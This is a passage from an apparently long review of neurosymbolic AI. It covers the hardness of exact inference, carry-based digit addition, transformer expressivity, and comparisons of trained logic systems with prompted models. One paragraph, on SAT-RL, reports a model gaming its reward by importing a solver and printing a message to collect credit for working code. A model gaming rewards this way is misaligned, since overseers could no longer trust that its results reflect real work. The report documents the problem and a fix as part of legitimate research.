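| true | false | false | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.3375 |
| true | false | true | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125 |
| true | true | true | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |
| false | true | true | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |
| | | | Total: 0.475 |

Three variables have eight assignments, but a hundred have more than 10^30, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. Weighted model counting is #P-hard, which makes it unlikely that any method, even one that avoids the list, is fast on every formula. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems that ask how many solutions something has, where a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most theorists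 believe that no such methods exist, but nobody has proved it.

A system like DeepProbLog must repeat such a count because the network's probabilities differ for every image and change after every update. Van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022), in *A-NeSI*, describe this as a potentially exponential computation for each training step and each test question. The gradient, which is all that training needs, is no easier to compute. Maene and colleagues show that the derivative with respect to one variable's probability is the count with that variable fixed as true minus the count with it fixed as false. In their example, fixing c as true gives 0.55 and fixing it as false gives 0.45, so the derivative is 0.10. They also show that adding a dummy variable turns any count into a derivative, so a fast way to compute gradients would also be a fast way to count.

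Gradient descent tolerates some noise, so a system could estimate the count by sampling. It would draw digits at random from the network's probabilities and record how often they add up to the label. But the smaller the count, the more draws this takes. Suppose the label for two four-digit numbers is 3916. Of the 100 million ways to read the eight images, 3,917 fit, so an untrained network would find one about once in 25,500 draws. Maene and colleagues trained a network on four-digit sums with exact inference and compared the sampled gradients with the true ones during training. The sampled gradients were useless at first and became accurate after about 700 training steps, when the network was already fairly sure of its digits. They prove that on large problems the network may have to get almost every variable right before sampling works at all.

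Guaranteeing a small relative error in an approximation is itself NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of search problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Maene and colleagues also tested approximations that take little compute but offer no guarantees, using 33 formulas from a yearly model-counting competition. None of these methods could reliably train towards satisfying the formulas, although exact solvers handled all 33 easily. The comparison somewhat favours exact methods, because the researchers chose only formulas that exact solvers could manage.

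### Moving the cost into a circuit

DeepProbLog compiles its rules into an arithmetic circuit so that it doesn't have to list the cases each time. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve et al., 2025) illustrates this with an alarm that should sound if there is a burglary or an earthquake. One network estimates the probability b of a burglary from video, and another estimates the probability e of an earthquake from a seismic sensor. Adding up the cases gives be + b(1 − e) + (1 − b)e. The compiled circuit computes b + (1 − b)e, which is equal because the earthquake doesn't matter if there is a burglary. The system can reuse this circuit for every new pair of readings, and each use takes time proportional to the number of operations in the circuit.

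Compilation therefore moves the difficulty of inference into the size of the circuit. If a formula offers few opportunities to simplify or share intermediate results, the circuit can grow exponentially, and the system may run out of time or memory while building it. No compiler can avoid this for every formula unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are wrong, because a compiler that quickly found small circuits for all formulas would also make it possible to count their satisfying assignments quickly.

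Fuzzy logic needs no such compilation. It can compute "x or y" as x + y − xy, whatever x and y stand for, so computation time grows only in proportion to the formula's length. But that expression gives the right probability only if x and y are independent, and parts of a formula that share variables usually aren't. When Derkinderen and colleagues trained with this rule on sums of four-digit and ten-digit numbers, two runs in ten failed to converge.

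### Adding two N-digit numbers

The hardness results concern the worst-case formulas of a given size. Multi-digit addition, the field's usual test of scaling, is much easier than the worst case.

If two N-digit numbers are shown as 2N images of single digits, there are 10^(2N) possible readings, which *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives as the size of the search space. Knowing the sum narrows this to at most 10^N pairs of numbers, because the first number then determines the second. Van Krieken and colleagues count 64 pairs of two-digit numbers that add up to 135, and around 10^15 pairs for a sum of two 15-digit numbers.

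Schoolchildren add such numbers column by column, and the same procedure works for probabilities. For the sum 135, the right-hand column must end in 5. Six pairs of digits add up to 5 and carry 0, while four pairs add up to 15 and carry 1. The left-hand column must come to 13, including any carry. Six pairs of digits add up to 13, and seven add up to the 12 needed when there is a carry. This gives the same 64 pairs (6 × 6 + 4 × 7) from only 23 column cases.

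To get a probability instead of a number of pairs, the program keeps two running totals, one for each possible carry. Let T_i(c) be the probability that the first i columns from the right produce the correct digits of the sum and pass on the carry c. At the start T_0(0) = 1 and T_0(1) = 0. If the next digit of the sum is s, then

T_{i+1}(c′) = Σ T_i(c) × p(a) × q(b), over all a, b and c with a + b + c = s + 10c′

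where p and q are the network's probabilities for the two digits in that column. There are ten values of a, ten of b and two of c, hence at most 200 cases a column. After the last column, the total for the carry that matches the sum's leading digit is the weighted model count, with no approximation.

| Digits in each number | Ways to read all the images | Pairs that fit one sum, at most | Column cases, at most |
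|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 200 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 400 |
| 4 | 10^8 | 10,000 | 800 |
| 15 | 10^30 | 10^15 | 3,000 |

The shortcut works because the columns affect one another only through the carry, which has two possible values, but a person still had to write it into the program. Derkinderen and colleagues trace the carry-based version to two papers from 2023, five years after DeepProbLog introduced the exercise. *DeepProofLog* (2025) uses a similar scheme with two tables indexed by digit position. With the original program, going from three digits to four multiplied the time for one query on a graphics processor by more than 300. With the carry-based program, the time for a batch rose only from 5.2 milliseconds at one digit to 6.1 at ten. At ten digits, Derkinderen and colleagues' system got the entire sum right 85 percent of the time. That corresponds to reading each of the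 20 images correctly about 99.2 percent of the time, so the remaining errors came mostly from misread images.

General-purpose search can easily miss the shortcut. Valentin and colleagues' algorithm fixes the digits one at a time and uses a separate routine, the "oracle", to check whether all completions or none give the required sum. It explores further only if the oracle can't yet tell. This saves a great deal of work, but between two and four digits each extra digit still multiplied the time per example by 13 to 16. With eight digits, exact inference timed out, although the column method needs at most 1,600 cases. As published, the algorithm repeats work because it follows two branches separately even when both have reached the same carry. However, it accepts any program that a person can write, whereas the carry recursion works only for addition.

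Derkinderen and colleagues warn that this kind of reduction is "not possible in general". If the labels were products instead of sums, a system that could always compute the count quickly could also factor large numbers, which nobody knows how to do quickly on an ordinary computer. Someone could set the digit probabilities so that the first number had to begin with a 1, check whether the count was zero, and then move on to the next digit. Linear arithmetic, which covers adding and scaling numbers, leaves more room for faster methods. *A Fast Convoluted Story* (2024) notes that exact inference over integer arithmetic is #P-hard in general, then speeds it up by several orders of magnitude with the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for combining distributions of sums.

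Computing something other than the total can also help. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) handles sums of numbers with up to 1,024 digits by adding a layer that makes the network's answer obey the rules. The layer goes through the variables in order, works out which values the earlier choices still allow, and shifts the probabilities just enough to make an allowed value the most probable. It never adds up all the valid answers. The worst case remains, though, because the method has to combine sets of rules that conflict before training, and there can be exponentially many such sets.

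### What transformers can compute

Neural networks also have limits. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input, so it can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve, using gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on. Adding long numbers is in TC0, so the proofs do not rule out a transformer that adds. Under standard conjectures, TC0 excludes following arbitrarily long chains of links, such as working out from a list of parents whether Abe is an ancestor of Bart.

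A transformer can also write out intermediate steps and read them back before answering, which researchers call chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps.

| Steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most what a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory, which still excludes the ancestor problem |
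| About n | Among other things, whatever a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the class P, the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

These are theorems about idealised transformers. The positive results assume a simplified form of attention and a slightly generalised normalisation step, and the numbers inside the network need more precision as the text grows. These results show that suitable parameters exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

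Their construction imitates a Turing machine, which moves along its tape one cell at a time, so a program of t steps can take about t² written steps. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that a transformer can follow an ordinary algorithm, such as a textbook sorting method, with an overhead that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the running time and input length. This requires a network that widens slowly with the input, reasoning steps made of vectors instead of words, or an extra recurrent layer. Such a transformer could do column addition in close to the usual number of steps.

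A transformer that writes polynomially many steps is limited to problems in P, just like a logic engine that runs in polynomial time. If the standard conjectures hold, neither can do exact weighted model counting for every formula. The problem itself is hard, so neural networks have no advantage at solving it exactly, but they do have an advantage in training. Predicting the next word takes the same amount of computation whether the text is about a shopping list or a #P-hard problem, and a wrong guess still yields a gradient. A system that trains by exact inference has to finish the count before it can learn anything from the example.

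### Can data alone teach logic?

In *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) argue for a more fundamental limit, that systems trained on data will never reason at the symbolic level, however much data they have. Their test case is the syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". Of the 256 forms, 24 are valid. They define a system as reaching the symbolic level if it recognises every valid form and can construct a counterexample to every invalid one.

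In one of their arguments, Dong and colleagues conclude that a language model cannot reach symbolic-level reasoning because its next-word probabilities come from a softmax and so add up to one. The premises above imply both "all A are C" and "some A are C" (traditional logic assumes that there are some A), but a model cannot give "all" and "some" a probability of 100 percent each. However, the probability of a word does not measure whether a conclusion is valid. Their own experiment asks about each form separately, and a model asked this way can answer yes to both conclusions with near certainty.

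They also argue that training stops once a system reaches 100 percent accuracy, so it can never move on from right answers to right reasoning. This assumes that training optimises accuracy, but it usually minimises a loss like the one in the digit exercise. A network that gives every correct answer a probability of 0.6 has perfect accuracy but a loss of about 0.51 per example, so gradient descent would continue. Developers can train a model on its explanations as well as its answers.

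The remaining arguments come from Euler Net, an image network that takes each premise as a drawing of two circles. "Some A are B" fits several drawings, so the table that generates the training data cannot distinguish all 24 valid forms. The network also tends to complete missing shapes, which is useful for recognising objects but can invalidate a proof. Both criticisms seem right, but neither extends to all possible training data, since a dataset could label every form in words. There are only 256 forms, so a network could even store the answers as a table.

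The experiments are more persuasive than the impossibility claim. Euler Net scored 99.8 percent on its benchmark but 56 percent on randomly drawn circles. Repeated retraining on its own errors raised the latter to 97.8 percent, but it then scored 76 percent on a new set of verbal syllogisms converted into circles. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI language model that has since been replaced, judged 98 to 100 percent of the forms correctly, depending on the wording. Its judgement and explanation were both correct for 90 to 93 percent. In the group's earlier tests, the best such scores were 46.9 percent for GPT-3.5 and 82.4 percent for GPT-4o, which looks more like steady improvement than a ceiling.

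Dong and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that perfect test results don't prove a system correct on every input. A logic engine can be proved correct on every input, but the proof would cover only the engine. A neurosymbolic system that learns to read digits from data can still misread one.

### What a worst-case theorem can explain

Neurosymbolic researchers dispute what follows from the hardness of inference. In a paper that came out of an October 2026 workshop of the French research organisation CNRS, Marra and colleagues accept that exact counting is #P-hard and that circuits can become very large. They reject the conclusion that neurosymbolic methods cannot scale, because the computation required also depends on the problem's structure, how a person encodes it and the accuracy needed. One of their examples is protein design. Proteins are chains built from 20 kinds of amino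 acid, so comparing all possible chains of a thousand amino acids would mean summing over 20^1000 sequences. Pseudo-likelihood instead estimates how probable each amino acid is given the others, which means comparing 20 options at each of a thousand positions. Marra and colleagues report training with thousands of interacting amino acids. However, the method relies on training examples that show the whole sequence, and in digit addition the labels leave out the digits.

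Besides EM-NeSy, Marra and colleagues cite Valentin and colleagues' algorithm as a counterexample to the belief that the symbolic part must be differentiable. The algorithm's search is ordinary branching code with no derivative, but it returns a sum of products of the network's probabilities, and that sum has a derivative however the code found the terms. Another method calls a solver on slightly altered scores and uses the change in its best answer as a substitute for the gradient, so it needs only the best assignment, not the total over all assignments. Marra and colleagues' paper is a position paper, and several of its examples are their own systems, but the logical point about differentiability doesn't depend on how well those systems perform.

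The theorem supports the inference-cost explanation only where a system computes exact totals and the rules have no structure to exploit. In those cases, computation grows exponentially and faster hardware helps little. But the theorem does not establish that any particular task requires exponential computation, and the field's favourite test of scaling turned out not to. Worst-case results can also be a poor guide to practice. Deciding whether a formula has any model is NP-complete, yet Marra and colleagues point out that solvers handle such problems with millions of variables. The theorem also does not cover logic tensor networks, which never compute the count.

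The history of the carry partly supports the contingency explanation. A method that children learn at school took five years to become part of the standard exercise, and a larger field might have adopted it sooner. But the carry is a shortcut for one task, and the next set of rules will need a different shortcut, from either a person or a compiler, which is the kind of effort Sutton objects to. The theorem suggests that his claim that built-in knowledge makes poor use of extra computation should hold for rules without usable structure and fail for rules like addition, where the carry lets ten times the computing power handle ten times as many digits.

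None of this applies to neurosymbolic AI as a whole. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) concede that probabilistic logics had trouble scaling, and describe the neural extension of weighted model counting as one of several branches of the field.

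## Controlled experiments: trained logic systems against large pretrained models

The hardness theorems matter most for problems too large for exact inference. On small problems, training through logic is feasible, but a person can now also skip the training and ask a large pretrained model what a picture shows. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on five benchmarks in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. The comparison came from within the field, as Mayur Naik, one of the group, had helped build both of the training systems they used.

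### Training against prompting

Stein and colleagues used two systems for neurosymbolic training, Scallop and ISED. Scallop is a relative of DeepProbLog that keeps only the most probable proofs, while ISED samples symbols and runs the program as a black box. Both learn from labels for the final answer. For neurosymbolic prompting, they prompted pretrained models to produce the symbols, using two to nine examples per prompt and no further training. When the task is to add five handwritten digits, for example, the model reads each digit separately and ordinary code adds them.

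Both arms of the experiment use the symbolic program, but they obtain its symbols in different ways. If prompting performs better, that is evidence against training through logic, but it does not test whether the program itself is useful.

| Benchmark | Task | Best trained system | Best prompted model | Training minus prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum5 | Add five handwritten digits | 0.975 (Scallop) | 0.860 (GPT-4o) | +0.11 |
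| HWF5 | Evaluate a handwritten expression with three digits and two operators | 0.966 (Scallop) | 0.710 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | +0.25 |
| CLUTRR | Work out how two people in a story are related | 0.400 (Scallop) | 0.790 (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) | −0.39 |
| Leaf | Name a plant from a photograph of a leaf | 0.823 (ISED) | 0.509 (GPT-4o) | +0.31 |
| CLEVR | Answer questions about a picture of simple solids | 0.750 (Scallop) | 0.900 (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) | −0.15 |

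The trained systems scored higher on three of the five benchmarks. On Sum5, the gap in digit-reading accuracy is smaller than the gap in scores, because one misread digit usually makes the whole sum wrong. If errors are independent, getting 86 percent of sums right means reading about 97 percent of digits correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for Scallop.

Stein and colleagues argue that computation spent on training a specialised network brings less and less benefit, because the gap closes as the pretrained models grow. The Qwen2.5-VL models, which come in three sizes, show this trend best.

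| Benchmark | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum5 | 0.075 | 0.595 | 0.790 | 0.975 |
| HWF5 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.250 | 0.966 |
| CLUTRR | 0.560 | 0.640 | 0.790 | 0.400 |
| Leaf | 0.215 | 0.335 | 0.390 | 0.823 |
| CLEVR | 0.250 | 0.650 | 0.900 | 0.750 |

Only on CLEVR does a prompted model clearly start behind Scallop and overtake it as it grows. On CLUTRR even the smallest Qwen model beats Scallop, which is unsurprising because the task is made of text. On Leaf, a tenfold increase in size added only 0.055 to accuracy. The paper's plot of accuracy against size does not include HWF5, where the other model families follow the trend less well. InternVL 2.5 scored 0.025 on HWF5 with 8 billion parameters, 0.140 with 38 billion and zero with 78 billion. The largest version got 83 percent of the Sum5 sums right, so it probably failed on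 HWF5 because of the operators or the format of its answers.

The prompted models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Current models would probably narrow the gaps on Sum5 and HWF5, where the only difficulty is reading handwriting. The study also doesn't equalize computation between the two arms. Scallop's networks are small and trained from scratch, while the pretrained models benefit from enormous training runs that the benchmark doesn't count. The comparison is fair for someone choosing a method today, but it doesn't show which approach makes better use of a given amount of computation.

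Stein and colleagues then added 3 percent random noise to the images, too little to affect a human reader. The trained systems lost 0.21 on HWF5 and 0.11 on Leaf, while the prompted ones lost 0.06 on each. The researchers conclude that neurosymbolic training overfits to the quirks of a dataset, and give the example of a scrawled digit that looks like a 1 but is labeled 2. Gemini read it as a 1 and Scallop as a 2. Scallop may have memorized the label, but its network may instead have learned how the people who wrote these digits tend to draw a 2, which is what one would want from it. Even with the noise, the trained systems stayed ahead on both benchmarks, though stronger noise on Sum5 pushed Scallop below the prompted models. Adding noise to the training images is a common remedy, so this weakness may be easy to reduce.

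They regard fine-tuning a pretrained model as a middle way, often preferable to prompting, and expect it to remain necessary in specialised fields that pretraining data hardly covers. *NePTune* (2025) is a system of this kind. A pretrained model supplies the symbols, and a program combines them with differentiable operations. Users can run the system without fine-tuning it, or they can fine-tune it through the program.

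### Right answers from wrong symbols

A network that learns only from final answers can get them right while misreading the symbols, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a program reports whether two pictured bits differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 will always give the right answer, and more examples of the same kind will never correct it. If someone reuses the network with another program, such as one that adds the bits, it can produce wrong answers. Digit addition is safer, because some sums, such as 0 and 18, can come from only one pair of digits.

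Stein and colleagues use a wider term, "symbol hallucination", which also covers cases where the program is faulty and only wrong symbols lead to the expected answer. The kinship example in Stein, Naik and colleagues' *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, is of this sort. Benjamin is Timothy's uncle, Timothy has a son called William, and William has two daughters, Christina and Connie. The question is how Benjamin is related to Connie, and the benchmark expects "uncle". Gemini extracted all the relations correctly, but the program could not derive an answer from them and returned "unknown". Scallop's network read Benjamin as Timothy's son, which would make him William's brother and therefore Connie's uncle, and the benchmark marked this correct. (Benjamin is really her great-grand-uncle, which is not among the permitted answers.)

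The program for Leaf is a decision tree, taken from a plant database, that identifies a species by the leaf's margin, shape and texture. For one leaf, Gemini predicted a smooth margin and a glossy texture, which led to the wrong species. For the same leaf, Scallop's network predicted a finely serrated margin and a smooth texture, which led to the correct species. A person can hardly make out either of these properties in the photograph.

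To measure how common this was, Stein and colleagues checked Scallop's symbols on the questions that Scallop answered correctly but a prompted Gemini got wrong. The symbols were correct in none of these cases on CLUTRR, 14 percent on CLEVR and 16 percent on Leaf. Leaf has no labels for the symbols, so ten people recruited online judged 15 disputed cases for each property. These judges rejected Scallop's reading in 58.8 percent of judgements about margins, 60 percent about shapes and 46.7 percent about textures.

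Those percentages are close to 50%, and the judges barely agreed with one another on texture. The cases are also a biased sample, picked because Gemini had failed on them, so they do not give an overall error rate for Scallop's symbols. But they do weaken the most impressive result for training, the 0.31 lead on Leaf, much of which seems to come from symbols that fit the decision tree better than they fit the leaf. The leads on Sum5 and HWF5 are harder to explain this way, because a consistent misreading is unlikely to give correct arithmetic across many different examples.

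Models can learn shortcuts even when no gradients pass through the logic. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to write input for logic solvers. The model gets one reward when the final answer is correct and another when its formula is logically equivalent to the true one. Without the equivalence reward, a model with 9 billion parameters still answered 91.2 percent of the puzzles correctly, but only 80.6 percent of its formulas were equivalent to the true ones. It also learned to earn a small reward for working code by importing a solver and printing a message. With the equivalence reward restored, accuracy rose to 97.2 percent and equivalence to 94 percent. However, this reward requires a correct formula for every training puzzle, the kind of label that neurosymbolic training was supposed to make unnecessary.

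### Learning from a tenth of the data

Prompting takes little effort from the user because someone else has already trained the model. Before that option existed, the usual argument for built-in structure was that it reduced the data needed for training. The tenfold saving that Jiayuan Mao described to Nature comes from CLEVR. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019), Mao and colleagues presented a system that learns from pictures paired with questions and answers. A detector finds the objects in a picture, a neural module classifies their properties, and a program derived from the question combines the results. The system learned from 5,000 of CLEVR's 70,000 training images. According to *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025), it reaches 98.9 percent accuracy with a tenth of the training data, 14 percent better than any rival that does not learn explicit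 concepts.

The saving is real, but the system had some help. Its detector was first trained on 4,000 CLEVR images in which every object was marked with an outline box. The system also assumes that every concept belongs to one of exactly four kinds of property (colour, shape, material and size), which is how the makers of CLEVR generated the pictures. *What's Left?* (2023) introduces LEFT, a more general system that doesn't make this assumption. With 10 percent of the data, LEFT does less well than the concept learner, but it beats every purely neural method at every amount of data tested. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from reasoning with programs, and only part of it from knowing how CLEVR was built.

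The CLEVR results come closer than the Stein study to testing the compute explanation, because they show how systems with and without structure perform as the training data grows. By Mao's account, a pure network also reaches 99 percent when trained on all 700,000 questions. The lead disappears, as the compute explanation predicts, but no system could beat a 99 percent score by more than one point. A harder test would be needed to find out whether the tenfold saving persists at larger scales.

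SR3D, a benchmark for identifying objects in three-dimensional scenes, leaves more room for improvement. NS3D, another neurosymbolic system, scores 0.426 on it with 0.5 percent of the data, 0.600 with 10 percent and 0.627 with all of it. The last 90 percent of the data added less than three points, even though the score was still far from perfect. This looks like the levelling-off that Sutton describes, but this is one system on one benchmark, and it may have stalled for other reasons, such as poor object detection.

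Scallop scored 75 percent on CLEVR in the Stein study, well below the 98.9 percent that the concept learner, a system trained through programs, had reached years earlier. Prompting therefore beat a weak baseline by 0.15, even allowing for differences between the two test set-ups.

### The robot that solved the Towers of Hanoi

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that favours structure. A simulated robot arm plays the Towers of Hanoi, moving a stack of blocks from one platform to another, one block at a time, without ever putting a larger block on a smaller one. One of the systems tested was π0, a large pretrained model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned it on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games with three blocks.

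The neurosymbolic competitor was trained on only 50 demonstrations of simple stacking, none of which showed a game. A logic solver used these demonstrations and some labels supplied by people to work out which actions exist and when each is allowed. A classical planner then searched for a sequence of actions leading from the starting position to the goal, and small neural networks carried out those actions. Duggan and colleagues also tested a version of π0 that received a correct plan one instruction at a time.

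| | Neurosymbolic system | π0 with one general instruction | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (not in the training data) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block game | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

Even with a perfect plan, π0 did not finish a single game (last column), so bad planning can't be the main reason it lost. This is a problem for Marcus's reading in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, which takes the result to show that language models are "an inefficient way to reason" out a plan.

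The first row suggests a simpler reason. A three-block game takes seven moves. If each move independently succeeds 87 percent of the time, all seven succeed 38 percent of the time, close to the 34 percent that Duggan and colleagues measured. A success rate of 99 percent per move gives 93 percent, close to the measured 95. Nearly all of the difference on three blocks would therefore come from how reliably each system picks up and places a block. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of π0's failures to inaccurate movements.

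The four-block game takes 15 moves. The same calculation gives a success rate of 86 percent for the neurosymbolic system, which actually reached 78 percent, and 12 percent for π0, which never succeeded. Both versions of π0 also began by repeating the opening of the three-block game, even when instructed to do something else. Structure does seem to help here, because the planner finds a new sequence for a new number of blocks without further training.

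The energy figures are the least ambiguous part of the study. Fine-tuning π0 used about 80 times as much energy as training the neurosymbolic system and took more than a day and a half instead of 34 minutes. The comparison favors π0 by excluding the energy used in its original training, although that training can serve many tasks, while the neurosymbolic system does only one. The planner, like the solvers in Sun and Meel's work, has no gradients passing through it, so the result supports neurosymbolic AI in the broad sense but has little to do with differentiable logic.

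Duggan and colleagues also asked three pretrained models to plan the games in words from pictures, and GPT-5 did much better than the two small ones. The small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, produced no valid plan in 50 attempts. GPT-5 produced an optimal plan in 84 percent of its attempts and an invalid one in the rest.

### Language models with and without a solver

Stein and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash reason step by step in words, without any program. It did worse than the version with a program on CLUTRR and CLEVR, and on CLUTRR the program kept its advantage as the chains of relations grew longer. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) had GPT-4o either reason in words or write code for a solver, to find out which kinds of problem a solver helps with.

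On grade-school arithmetic problems, reasoning in words got 94.6 percent correct, compared with 87.7 for code. On questions about everyday science, where the model has to link facts into an argument, the scores were 81.8 percent for words and 27.4 for the formal approach. Both tasks depend heavily on unstated information, which is easily lost when the model translates the text into formal statements. The result reversed on zebra puzzles, which describe a row of houses whose owners differ in name, pet, drink and so on. The clues leave only one possible arrangement, but six houses with six kinds of attribute allow about 10^17 before any clues are applied. On hard puzzles, GPT-4o got 8.9 percent right in words and 62.1 percent with a solver and one worked example. CodeLlama, a much weaker model with 13 billion parameters, got 20 percent right with a solver, more than GPT-4o did without one.

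A solver's results depend on the quality of its input, which small models often lack the skill to write. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) reports that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often produced invalid formal statements, and that fine-tuning on 5,000 examples improved their results by 33 to 37.5 percent. Scale helps the symbolic approach in this respect, because more capable models are better at translating problems into formal statements.

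Sun and Meel tested whether training can make up for size. Each of their puzzles presents a set of constraints as a story, and the model must decide whether they can all hold at once. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with solvers scored 97.2 percent, ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna (92 percent) and Claude Sonnet 5 (93 percent), two much more capable general models without such training. The same small model scored 83.5 percent when Sun and Meel trained it to run code but did not steer it towards solvers. On Enigmata, a collection of 36 kinds of puzzle that it had not trained on, the solver-trained model scored 59.9 percent, well behind the two general models at 70.9 and 72.5. It still beat both on code-breaking and logic puzzles but fell far behind on grid puzzles such as sudoku, scoring 53.4 percent to Claude Sonnet 5's 86.1. Solvers handle sudoku easily, so the small model probably failed at turning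 the grid into constraints.

*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) varied both model size and logical structure, using newer models than the Stein study. In each task, the model sees a few images that follow a hidden rule and a few that break it, then has to decide which new images follow it. The paper's system uses a pretrained model to list the objects, properties and actions in every image, then searches for a short logical program that separates the two groups. Nothing is trained, so the study compares prompting with and without a program. The table gives the gain from the program, in percentage points, for two sizes of the same model.

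| Dataset | InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | InternVL3, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bongard-HOI (people handling objects) | +17.2 | +7.4 |
| Bongard-OpenWorld (varied photographs) | +8.3 | +2.2 |
| Bongard-RWR (abstract concepts in photographs) | +6.7 | +1.4 |
| COCOLogic (photographs, compound rules) | +9.5 | −1.7 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 (computer-drawn solids, compound rules) | +26.1 | +25.0 |

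On photographs, the program helped the larger model much less, or even lowered its score. On CLEVR-Hans3 the gain hardly changed, but results from GPT-5 make it unclear whether the program has a lasting advantage on compound rules in unfamiliar images. GPT-5 scored 65 percent on CLEVR-Hans3 when reasoning at length in words, and 70 percent with the program and a lighter reasoning setting. A gain of 5 points on three tasks, from one run, could easily be chance. The saving in computation was larger. With the program and no extended reasoning, GPT-5 scored 68.3 percent and used about a twelfth as many tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

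Wüst and colleagues also raised the number of example images from 20 to 100. The versions with a program improved, while the plain models stayed the same or got worse. From Sutton's argument, one would expect structured systems to make poorer use of additional resources, not better. However, the plain models received all the images in a single prompt and were not trained on them, so this is evidence about long prompts more than about learning.

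Planning shows most clearly how fast the advantage can shrink. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new planning tasks in eight domains and gave them to language models without tools. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best classical planner, which had 30 minutes for each task. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string, GPT-5 fell to 152 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only to 231.

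Results varied widely by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where a plan repeats the same few actions, and the best planner solved 38. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, where one wrong push can make the goal unreachable, Gemini solved 15 and the best planner 22. In Rovers, which involves coordinating several vehicles, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner 34. Together with the Zebra puzzles, this suggests that structured systems lose their advantage first on problems where a model can find and follow a routine, and keep it longest where many choices constrain one another. The Zebra results come from GPT-4o, however, and may not hold for current models, given the rise from 20 to 245 planning tasks solved. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners also keep a decisive lead when the task is to find the shortest plan instead of any valid one.

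The planners also need far less computing power. They ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models in the comparison, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory and solved only 157 tasks.

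## Measurements: whether better hardware and software remove the limit

Training through logic has to keep pace with a neural network on a graphics processor. According to the contingency explanation, it fell behind because those processors suit neural networks much better. Since 2022, several research groups have built much faster inference for neurosymbolic systems, so researchers can now check how large the disadvantage was and what happened when it shrank.

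### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, gave this argument its general form. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time multiplied large matrices very slowly because they moved data through a single narrow channel. Graphics processors, developed for games and animation, do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats in images. A year later, another group did the same with two such cores and four graphics processors.

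Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured Lisp and Prolog, two programming languages well suited to logic, and engineers designed several special machines around them in the 1980s. Hooker suspects that this support contributed to symbolic AI's long popularity. But symbolic AI later lost ground despite having machines built for it, so suitable hardware was evidently not enough.

The closest parallel to differentiable logic is Hooker's example of capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition. Their unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors. She concedes that nobody can easily tell whether such an idea would have succeeded on other hardware, but for differentiable logic, part of the answer is now available.

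### What logic does to a graphics processor

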